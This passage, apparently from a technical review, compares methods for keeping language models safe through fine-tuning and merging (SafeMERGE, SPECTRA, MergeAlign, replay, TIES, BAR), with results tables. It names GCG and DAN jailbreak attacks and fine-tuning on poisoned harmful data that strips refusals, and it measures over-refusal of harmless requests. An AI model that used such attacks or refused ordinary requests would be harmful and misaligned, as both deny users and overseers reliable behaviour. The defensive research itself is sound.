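SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the skill and had the lowest or joint lowest harmfulness in three of the four columns. RESTA was safer on Llama's medical task but lost almost everything the model had learned. On Qwen, SafeMERGE gave less than half as many harmful answers as the original model. This improvement comes from the extra safety training. Plain averaging would be unlikely to make the model safer than the original, because the original is the safe model being averaged in.

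The choice of merging rule affected this method too. DARE gave results similar to linear averaging. TIES did well on Llama's mathematics task but poorly on the other three, where the model was about as harmful as it was without repair.

It is less clear how much the test in step 3 contributes. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of alignment training matter for skills as much as for safety, which casts doubt on any method that uses them to locate damage. The main results of *SafeMERGE* also include no control that merges the same number of randomly chosen layers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models and picked the training settings that gave the best accuracy, as a developer would. Safe LoRA, which uses the same safe direction, lowered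 an 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on science questions from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%. But it improved both accuracy and safety on a Qwen model of the same size trained on mathematics.

The strongest evidence against SafeMERGE is that it made models refuse more harmless requests. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied it to five public models for medicine, law and finance, then gave them 1,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. The share refused rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, with an average of 15.0. An increase of that size would be unacceptable in most products. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and SafeMERGE's behaviour depends on its threshold, weights and safety data, so a more careful setup might do better. But mixing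 in an adapter trained on refusals could plausibly have this effect, and Djuhera and colleagues' main comparison didn't include a measure that would have detected it.

The rival method, SPECTRA, changes much less of the model. It takes the refusal direction r from the aligned model and changes selected weight matrices of the fine-tuned model to

W + α · r rᵀ Π W

where Π is a projection onto the outputs that are most active on harmful prompts. The added term should therefore stay small on harmless ones. It raised refusals of harmless instructions by 0.2 points on average. On a medical version of Gemma-2-9B it cut the ASR on harmful medical requests from 20.0% to 5.4%, but on a financial version of Llama 2 the corresponding figure only fell from 8.5% to 7.1%.

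Chhabra and colleagues also compared the aligned model's refusal direction with the one they found in the fine-tuned medical Llama. In this test they added each direction without the projection Π and attacked the model with GCG, an automated search for text that breaks refusals. The attack succeeded 31% of the time on the unrepaired model, 25% with the fine-tuned model's own direction added and 4% with the aligned model's. The aligned model's direction still worked in the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning had not completely reorganised refusal, and averaging relies on much the same continuity between the two models.

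### MergeAlign: adding a domain vector to an aligned model

Some specialist models never had safety training to lose. Their developers took a pretrained base model and continued training it on medical or financial text, while the base model's publisher separately turned it into an aligned chat model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, merge these two descendants of one base. Their method, MergeAlign, calculates a task vector for each and adds both to the base:

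θ(merged) = θ(base) + [θ(domain) − θ(base)] + [θ(aligned) − θ(base)]

One θ(base) cancels, leaving the aligned model plus the complete domain vector. MergeAlign therefore keeps both changes at full strength, whereas the midpoint between the specialist and the aligned model would keep half of each.

Thakkar and colleagues applied this to medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. The merged models were about as safe as the aligned one and lost little domain skill. Using SLERP to merge the specialist and aligned models gave similar domain scores but was about 10% worse on safety. The researchers suggest interference as the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that SLERP is a kind of average, so it includes only part of the alignment vector.

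MergeAlign was also compared with safety training of the medical model by ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Safety here is the percentage of safe answers to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Method | Medical score | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with LoRA | 59.8 | 81.5 |
| ORPO with LoRA, better safety data | 60.3 | 86.1 |
| ORPO, full fine-tuning | 58.6 | 89.6 |
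| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 |

The comparison favours merging partly because Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the merged models, had already been through Meta's own safety training, which is far more extensive than anything the researchers could run on a public dataset. A developer without a strongly aligned sibling model would not get 99.7% by merging in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test a weaker one on medicine or finance.

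With Qwen2.5 models, MergeAlign made a code specialist safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics specialist both less safe and worse at mathematics. Randomly dropping half of each task vector before merging, as in DARE, helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues think mathematical reasoning may be unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights. That would explain the lost skill but not the drop in safety, which looks more like a conflict between the two updates. The same aligned model had merged well with the code specialist, so a developer cannot infer from one successful merge that the next will work.

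### Merging compared with replay

None of these studies compares merging with the range of methods that protect safety during training. Alssum and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, though MagMax is the only merging method in it. The table shows results for their Llama-2-7B model, which they taught to refuse and then fine-tuned on mathematics, film reviews or code. Each entry gives the ASR followed by the task score.

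| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
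| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

DER, Refresh Learning and A-GEM use stored safety examples during training. Refresh Learning replays them and adds short unlearning steps meant to remove unimportant information. A-GEM computes the gradient on the safety examples and removes any part of the task gradient that points against it. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety and uses no stored examples in training.

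MagMax removed most of the damage on mathematics and code, but its ASR was many times higher than that of the three methods that use stored examples. Access to safety data does not explain the whole gap, because Learning without Forgetting also trains without safety data and had a lower ASR than MagMax on mathematics and code. However, Learning without Forgetting scored lower on mathematics, at 20.4 compared with 22.8 for MagMax.

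The evidence that MagMax damages skill is weaker. It scored 14.6% on code, against 20.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the HumanEval test has only 164 problems, so the difference is ten problems. On mathematics, MagMax scored slightly better than DER. The film-review figures should also be treated with caution. A model trained to answer "positive" or "negative" may answer harmful requests the same way, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard, the judge in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, often labels meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe.

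Alssum and colleagues ran their harder test, with 10% harmful data, on only the most promising methods. MagMax was not among them, so its performance on poisoned data is unknown. They also tested three existing defences: SafeInstruct, Lisa and Safe LoRA.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| SafeInstruct | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
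| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |

DER's ASR stayed below 6% on every task, while A-GEM lost much of its protection. Learning without Forgetting has the same three ASR figures as with clean data, which is an unlikely coincidence and may be a reporting error. When the researchers raised the harmful share of the mathematics data to 30%, the ASR was 4.8% for DER, 7.1% for Lisa and 59.9% for Learning without Forgetting. DER also needed little safety data, as its ASR on the original poisoned mathematics data rose only from 2.3% to 3.5% with 50 stored examples instead of 250.

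DER's weakness was over-refusal. After training on the poisoned data with DER, refusal rates on safe prompts were 14.4% for mathematics, 8.9% for film reviews and 16.1% for code, compared with at most 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting. The paper doesn't give the rate for the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may only have preserved over-refusal that was already there, as it did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment.

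The ranking changed somewhat on two other models fine-tuned on mathematics:

| Method | Gemma-2B, ASR / score | Mistral-7B, ASR / score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 / 30.4 | 83.7 / 49.8 |
| DER | 4.0 / 32.6 | 7.1 / 48.2 |
| Lisa | 0.6 / 21.0 | 19.5 / 48.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 11.1 / 28.2 | 12.5 / 36.6 |

DER offered the best balance on both models, although Lisa was safer on Gemma and scored nine points lower in mathematics. The test included no merging methods.

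On this evidence, DER is a better choice than MagMax, but that doesn't mean replay beats merging in general, because MagMax is an unusual merging rule. It selects changes by size, so it restores a change from safety training that fine-tuning shrank. But where fine-tuning moved a weight further from its value before safety training, MagMax keeps the new value in full, even if that is harmful. Plain averaging would reduce both kinds of change made by fine-tuning, by an amount the developer could adjust.

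The starting models also differ. Farn and colleagues averaged with commercial models that had undergone extensive alignment, while Alssum and colleagues averaged with a base model trained on 10,000 safety examples. Only one comparison between merging and adding safety data used the same models and tasks. In it, SafeMERGE did at least as well as SafeInstruct on DirectHarm in all four cases. SafeInstruct is a simple form of replay, and none of these studies compared plain averaging or SafeMERGE with DER.

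### Averaging with an unaligned base model

The same formula can remove safety if the other model is unaligned. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged instruct models with the pretrained base models they came from to correct overconfidence. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 0.53 for the instruct version. An equal mixture of the two halved the instruct model's gap to 0.27 and scored 44.1%, higher than either the base (42.4%) or the instruct model (39.8%).

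Safety fell much more steeply. The researchers measured it with ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language where higher scores are better, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower scores are better.

| Share of instruct model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
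| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Instruction training added 43 points to Gemma's ToxiGen score, and mixing in 10% of the base model removed 28 of them. The same mixture removed all of Qwen's gain. The quadratic sketch at the start of this section predicts a loss of only about 1%. When the two models were mixed equally, which is close to the best setting for accuracy on MMLU-Pro, Gemma's ToxiGen score fell back to the level of its base model.

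The LM Evaluation Harness, the software the researchers used, normally runs ToxiGen as a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hateful, so these scores don't show how many harmful requests the models would have refused. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a base model and at the three lowest shares of the instruct model, which could mean that it gave the same answer nearly every time. The merged models may therefore have lost the ability to recognise or label hateful text.

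Hu, Minixhofer and Collier respond to the safety concern by arguing that the base model is already public and forms a "Safety Floor". They say any mixture is at least as safe as the base model, so releasing one adds no new risk. The results in their table contradict the claim that every mixture is at least as safe. All nine Qwen mixtures scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and six of them scored above it on WMDP. All nine Gemma mixtures scored higher on WMDP than either parent. The differences are small, and chance could account for some of them, but averaging the models does not guarantee a safety floor. The paper's main finding is that a mixture can be more capable than both of its parents, and the same could happen with a harmful capability.

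A mixture can also be more useful than the base model to someone with bad intentions, even if it is no more toxic. The base Gemma followed 19.4% of the instructions in a standard test, while the mixture with 80% of the instruct model followed 67.1%. The stronger argument is that anyone with both public models can average them at home in minutes, so publishing the result gives a determined person little that is new. That argument doesn't apply to a company that wants to replace an instruct model in a live product with a better-calibrated mixture. Its users would otherwise have had the instruct model, and every mixture scored at least 23 points lower than the instruct model on ToxiGen. The researchers advise thorough safety testing before anyone deploys a mixture.

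## Merging several specialists, one of them trained for safety

A developer who needs several new skills can train one specialist for each skill and another only for safety, then merge them all. The teams working on mathematics and code then never have to handle safety data. But the safety update has to remain effective after it is merged with several updates that never taught the model to refuse anything.

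Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested this on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each size, they trained five rank-16 LoRA adapters, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety, with 10,000 examples per adapter. They then merged all five and measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests from HarmBench. Higher scores are better, unlike with ASR.

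Developers normally stop training at the step with the lowest error on held-out examples (T*). Kozodoi and colleagues also varied how long they trained the adapters, saving each one at eight points between a quarter of T* and five times T*.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The skill score is the average score on tests for the four subjects other than safety. Greedy Soup adds specialists to the merge one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the merged model's score on held-out data.

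| Merging rule | Skill score at T* | Refusals at T* (%) | Best refusals at any length (%) | Refusals at 5 × T* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 48.1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Greedy Soup | 56.3 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| DARE+TIES | 51.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| TIES | 51.1 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |

At its best, TIES produced a model that refused more than two and a half times as often as one made by simple averaging. The smaller models refused less under every merging rule. With 2 billion parameters, the best refusal rates ranged from 12.5% for averaging to 45.5% for DARE+TIES. With 0.8 billion, no merged model refused more than 24.0% of the time.

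Kozodoi and colleagues give no refusal rate for the safety adapter alone or for the starting model, so we can't tell from these figures how much safety was lost in merging. TIES preserved nearly all of the adapter's effect if the adapter alone refused 70% of the requests, but lost more than a quarter of it if the adapter refused 95%. Kozodoi and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so some merges may have scored higher partly by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

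### How averaging dilutes the safety update

When a developer averages five specialists, each update shrinks to a fifth of its size. A weight that only safety training changed therefore loses four fifths of that change. Under the quadratic sketch used earlier for two models, the safety update would keep 36% of its benefit in a merge of five and 19% in a merge of ten.

The true loss is probably larger, because the sketch assumes that the other four updates don't affect refusal, and fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens it. Refusal may also need a minimum strength, as it seemed to in Gudipudi and colleagues' adapter mixture.

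Kozodoi and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the factor λ in task arithmetic. In the standard form of the rule, the safety update therefore keeps at least half of its size, but so do the updates that work against refusal.

TIES avoids the dilution at weights where it trims the other updates. In this experiment, it trimmed the smaller half of the changes in each update. Suppose safety training changed a weight by 5 and the other four specialists' changes to it were small enough to be trimmed. Averaging would leave a change of about 1, while TIES would keep the full 5. This works only if the safety update is large at weights where the others are small. Kozodoi and colleagues think it is, because refusal seems to need only a localised change, but they did not test this directly.

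### Choosing by accuracy and training for longer

Greedy Soup keeps or drops each candidate based on the accuracy of the merged model. Learning to refuse doesn't improve performance on mathematics or code, so the safety adapter can easily be dropped. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the soups refused so rarely.

A developer who compares merging rules by skill alone runs a similar risk. At T*, task arithmetic had the best skill score. Greedy Soup had the second best but the lowest refusal rate. TIES scored seven points below task arithmetic on skills, but its refusal rate was 11.5 points higher.

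Training the adapters for longer widened the gap between averaging and TIES. Past T*, an adapter increasingly fits peculiarities of its own training data. Averaging passes all of them on to the merged model, whereas TIES removes many of them by trimming and by the vote on signs. With averaging, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 64.8% at a quarter of T* to 20.3% at five times T*. With TIES, it rose from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7%. A model as damaged as the averaged one may fail to refuse because it no longer produces sensible answers, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that it is willing to help.

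Kozodoi and colleagues therefore recommend training specialists past T* before merging them with TIES or DARE+TIES. Their refusal results support this mainly at 4 billion parameters. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate under TIES fell from 36.0% at T* to 16.5% at three times T*, while the rate under task arithmetic stayed at about 30%. On the smallest model, refusals showed no clear trend under either rule. All the rates are multiples of half a per cent, which suggests about 200 test requests and a sampling error of up to 3.5 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

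The recipe may also depend on the adapters. Kozodoi and colleagues measured loss along the straight line between pairs of specialists and found only a moderate rise, even at five times T*. They attribute this to the low rank of the updates. Specialists trained separately for much longer, with all weights updated, can end up too far apart to merge.

### Merging compared with joint training

Two papers with the same main title argue that merging protects safety better than the usual alternative, joint training, in which one model learns from all the data at once. Joint training normally protects safety better than sequential fine-tuning, because the model sees safety examples throughout. If merging protects safety better than joint training, that would suggest it also does better than sequential fine-tuning, but this needs its own test.

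In the earlier paper, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a team at the AI company Cohere started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that had not been optimised for safety. They trained one copy on general instructions and another on safety data, both in six languages, and merged the two. They compared the merged model with a single model trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data.

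They did this once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, and once with further training by DPO. The first figure in each entry below is the percentage reduction in harmful answers compared with Aya 23. The second is how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to Aya 23's on ordinary prompts.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, 15% safety data | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
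| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 | 68.2 / 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| SLERP | 58.2 / 72.6 | 57.8 / 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| DARE+TIES | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 |

SLERP beat joint training on both measures in both columns of the table. The other results were mixed. On average, the merges after SFT reduced harm by about 4.5 points less than joint training did. TIES was the least safe merge after SFT and the safest after DPO, where it also had the lowest preference score in the table. The paper's headline gains over joint training, about 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, come from two different merges.

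Joint training may also have been a weak baseline here. After DPO, the model trained only on safety data scored better than the jointly trained model on both measures, which suggests that 15% was too little safety data or that the mixture was poorly tuned. The safety-only model also scored better than the TIES merge on both measures.

Aakanksha and colleagues reduced harm by 61.2% when they merged the SFT models with SLERP and then applied DPO, and by 57.8% when they applied DPO before merging. The preference score was four points lower when they merged first.

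A second experiment suggests a way around dilution. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the six languages, with 15% safety data in every one, and merged them with TIES. The result gave up to 6.6% fewer harmful answers than joint training on all six languages. If every specialist's update contains the same safety component s as well as its own skill, then

average of (skillᵢ + s) = average of the skills + s

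and the safety component keeps its full size however many models the developer merges. Real updates will not share an identical component, so this is only an idealisation. The number of models still mattered, because merging three languages gave better results than merging six, by about two points on safety and six on general performance.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, repeated the comparison for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness at once. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on ten sets of preference data. They tried three ways of mixing the data for joint training and twelve methods for merging, with five specialists trained per model.

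Their overall score is the average relative gain on the three aims. On Llama, the best data mixture gained 10.2%, plain averaging 7.4% and TIES 0.5%. On Mistral, the gains were 1.5%, 0.0% and 1.0% respectively. Only more elaborate merging rules beat the best mixture. The researchers' own rule, RESM, gained 15.0% on Llama and 3.4% on Mistral. It splits each update into singular directions, makes the directions of different specialists perpendicular, and gives more weight to updates that contain unusually large changes.

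The harmlessness score combines two tests whose results differ. Salad-Bench measures safe behaviour on harmful prompts, and OR-Bench measures over-refusal. Higher scores are better on both.

| Version | Llama, Salad-Bench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, Salad-Bench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain averaging | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
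| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama, RESM's large gain in harmlessness came entirely from less over-refusal. The merged model was slightly less safe than the original on harmful prompts, but this was a good trade-off because the original had refused far too much. On Mistral, RESM improved both over-refusal and safety on harmful prompts.

Yang and colleagues also compared merging with sequential training. They trained a model in three rounds of DPO, first for helpfulness and honesty, then for helpfulness and harmlessness, then for helpfulness alone. They report that RESM did better than the final model across the three aims. This favours merging, but every round was a form of alignment training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that learns medicine or code after its safety training.

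### Merging with a less safe specialist

The comparisons so far used specialists that the researchers had trained themselves. Developers often merge public models instead, and may never have checked their safety. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They merged two instruction-tuned models, each with a specialist that was not very safe: Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH (science and mathematics), and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM (biology).

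The result depends on how much weight each model gets in the merge. Hammoud and colleagues first searched by hand for the weights with the best accuracy in the specialist's subject. They then let EvoMM, an evolutionary search method, choose the weights automatically using questions from that subject. Finally, they added safety examples, so that the search minimised

loss(safety examples) + α · loss(subject questions)

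with α = 0.3. The search changes only the merging weights and a few settings of the merging rule, so it needs no further training of the models. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful questions, and the models in the merge supplied the refusals.

The table shows the results with TIES. The first figure is the percentage of safe answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts, and the second is accuracy in the specialist's subject.

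| Model or method | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 91.5 / 49.6 | 97.9 / 68.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 / 53.1 | 48.3 / 71.8 |
| Merge, manual search | 72.7 / 53.7 | 89.3 / 74.1 |
| Merge, subject questions only | 61.6 / 52.0 | 79.8 / 73.2 |
| Merge, with safety examples | 78.1 / 54.2 | 96.0 / 73.6 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for the second pair. After the manual search, that merge gave 89.3% safe answers, much closer to Llama than to OpenBioLLM. More worryingly, a merge can be less safe than any of its parts. When the search used only subject questions, the merge of the first pair gave 61.6% safe answers, fewer than MAmmoTH alone. The same procedure merged three models that separately gave 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% safe answers into one that gave 49.1%.

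Adding safety examples raised the safety of that three-model merge to 76.6% without lowering its accuracy. The method needed few examples. With 200 safety examples and 200 subject questions, the Llama merge gave 95.6% safe answers, compared with 96.0% with 1,000 of each. But the results depended on the models. The best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH under any rule reached only 78.3%, compared with 91.5% for Mistral alone. Hammoud and colleagues note that at least one model in the merge must already be safe, because the method has no other source of refusals. They did not test whether the merged models refused harmless requests more often.

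### When refusal displaces another ability

Safety can also survive a merge too well. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety specialists. They fully fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3. A moderation system might need both abilities, because a grade allows it to treat a doubtful question differently from a dangerous one.

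All merges gave the two models equal weight. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Simple averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE+TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

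Every merged model kept most of the refusals but lost the grading skill. Random guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so scores this low suggest the models had mostly stopped giving grades.

The two updates were almost perpendicular rather than opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. But the refusal update was four to five times larger in every layer, and the refusal specialist had trained on 262,000 examples, compared with about 9,000 for the grading specialist. Where the two updates had opposite signs, the refusal update's sign prevailed 73.5% of the time.

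To test whether size was the cause, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, which produced an update with far fewer large changes. With DARE+TIES, the outcome reversed. Correct grades rose to 20.0% and refused jailbreaks fell to 29.2%. With TIES, only 0.4% of grades were correct, while the model refused 69.2% of jailbreaks. Size therefore seems to matter, but it does not explain everything. The new specialist was also worse at refusing before merging, at 77.0%, so the experiment changed two things at once. Scaling the two original updates to the same size before merging would be a cleaner test, which the researchers leave for future work.

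This result complicates the one from Kozodoi and colleagues. Simple averaging preserved most refusals here because it combined only two models and the safety update was much larger than the other. Dilution therefore depends on the relative size of the safety update as well as the number of models. The table also reports refusals of harmless prompts, which Kozodoi and colleagues did not measure. TIES and DARE+TIES refused the most jailbreaks, but also more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, compared with 19.0% for averaging and 7.1% for the original model. If the same happened on Qwen, part of the advantage of TIES in refusing harmful requests would come from over-refusal. The small model and the unusual pair of tasks limit this comparison.

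### Restricting the specialists before merging

All these merging rules try to resolve conflicts after training. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, reduce them beforehand with a method called Subspace Tuning. For each weight matrix, they find the input and output directions along which it acts most strongly, store the output directions in U and the input directions in V, and replace every training update ΔW with

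(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

This removes any part of the update that reads from or writes to the protected directions. Subspace Tuning normally protects the strongest 99%, so the new skill has to fit into the remaining 1%, which it usually can. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on medical questions cut its average score on five general tests from 81.0 to 36.3, while Subspace Tuning left it at 78.9. The two versions had almost equal medical scores.

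Chavan and colleagues then trained separate specialists for science, medicine and finance and added up their full task vectors, without tuning the weight given to each. They compared each merged model with its original specialists. Specialists trained by ordinary fine-tuning interfered strongly with each other, and the damage grew when a third was added. With Subspace Tuning, merges of two stayed close to the original specialists, and the merge of three lost much less than the merge of three ordinarily fine-tuned specialists.

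The method keeps each specialist's update out of the base model's main directions but doesn't separate the updates from each other, so two updates can still interfere in the 1% open to both. The lower interference probably comes from preserving the directions that all the specialists rely on.

The merging experiment measured only skills, and none of the general tests measured refusal. Whether Subspace Tuning would protect safety depends on where in the weights the safety behaviour lies. Chavan and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning, which developers often use for safety training, mostly changes weights outside the main directions. If refusal depends on those changes, some of it could lie in the part of the weights that the method leaves open to new skills.

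## Separate experts with a router

Merging puts every specialist into the same set of weights, where their updates can weaken or cancel one another. A developer with enough memory can instead keep the specialists separate and train a router to set how much each contributes. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with sequential training, joint retraining and merging, all from the same starting model. The study comes closest so far to a direct comparison of the main approaches, although it doesn't include isolated adapters.

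### How BAR combines its experts

Their method is called BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route. The starting model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, an open model, with training in chat and instruction following. Each of its layers has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. BAR places several feed-forward networks side by side in every layer:

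1. The researchers freeze the original feed-forward networks, which become the "anchor expert".
2. They train four new experts separately, each beside its own copy of the anchor. The maths and code experts go through mid-training (further pretraining on text from their subject), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts get only supervised fine-tuning.
3. They put the anchor and the four experts into one model. The experts have to share the remaining layers, so where separate training made those layers diverge, the researchers average them.
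4. They freeze everything and train only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all subjects.

The router is a small linear layer that gives each expert a weight for each token:

output = Σ wᵢ(token) · expertᵢ(token)

By default all five experts are active, so the router sets their proportions and never excludes one completely.

Step 3 makes the isolation only partial. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the layers that read and write tokens, and reinforcement learning changed the attention layers too. Only the maths and code experts had reinforcement learning, so averaging over the four new experts should give

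attention(merged) = attention(original) + ¼ · [change(maths) + change(code)]

The safety expert therefore runs on attention layers that differ from those it trained with, and adding another expert would change the average again. Freezing the shared layers would avoid this, but experts trained that way perform worse. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 when training could update the token layers and 20.3 when it could not.

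### Safety and skill compared

The safety score is the average of five tests. Four mainly measure refusal of harmful requests, and the fifth measures how often the model answers harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| Safety expert alone, with anchor | 94.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
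| BAR, all experts | 94.0 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| BTX | 93.9 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| Continual post-training | 93.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| Retraining on everything, no mid-training | 92.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Retraining on everything, with mid-training | 90.4 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Dense merging, no mid-training | 78.5 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| Dense merging, with mid-training | 9.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

BTX, an earlier design, trains a complete, independent model for each subject and then combines the models with a router. Continual post-training is sequential fine-tuning on the new subjects, and dense merging is weight averaging.

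BAR beat continual post-training by 0.9 points on safety and 11.2 on maths. The safety difference is too small to mean much, because Morrison and colleagues report two sets of results for what appears to be the same BAR model, and the share of harmless prompts it answered is 88.0% in one and 90.8% in the other. The maths difference is large, but BAR's maths expert had mid-training and the continually post-trained model did not. Mid-training raised the maths score of retraining on everything by seven points, to the same level as BAR, so much of BAR's maths lead may come from the extra data.

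The comparison also gives little evidence about preserving old alignment, because every rival method trained on the new safety data and the starting model had little safety behaviour to lose. The experiment does show that a newly trained safety expert works almost as well after it is combined with three other experts, and that it still works when they are later changed. When the researchers replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and the safety score fell from 94.3 to 94.0.

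Dense merging did much worse, for different reasons with and without mid-training. Without it, the merged model scored 78.5, about the same as the individual maths, code and tool-use experts after fine-tuning (72.7 to 79.1), none of which had trained on the safety data. Averaging therefore seems to have removed most of the safety expert's contribution, as expected from the dilution argument. With mid-training, the models had moved too far apart to merge successfully. The merged model scored zero on MMLU and answered only 2.4% of the harmless prompts, so its safety score of 9.1 reflects general failure more than a tendency to comply with harmful requests.

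### Over-refusal inside the safety score

BAR and retraining differ in a way that the average doesn't show. The table gives scores on three of the harmful-request tests, where higher is safer, and the percentage of harmless prompts answered. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts found online.

| Model | HarmBench | TrustLLM | DAN | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.8 | 21.8 | 13.3 | 100.0 |
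| BAR without its safety expert | 62.8 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 98.8 |
| BAR, all experts | 90.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Continual post-training | 87.5 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Retraining, no mid-training | 87.5 | 86.0 | 92.3 | 98.8 |

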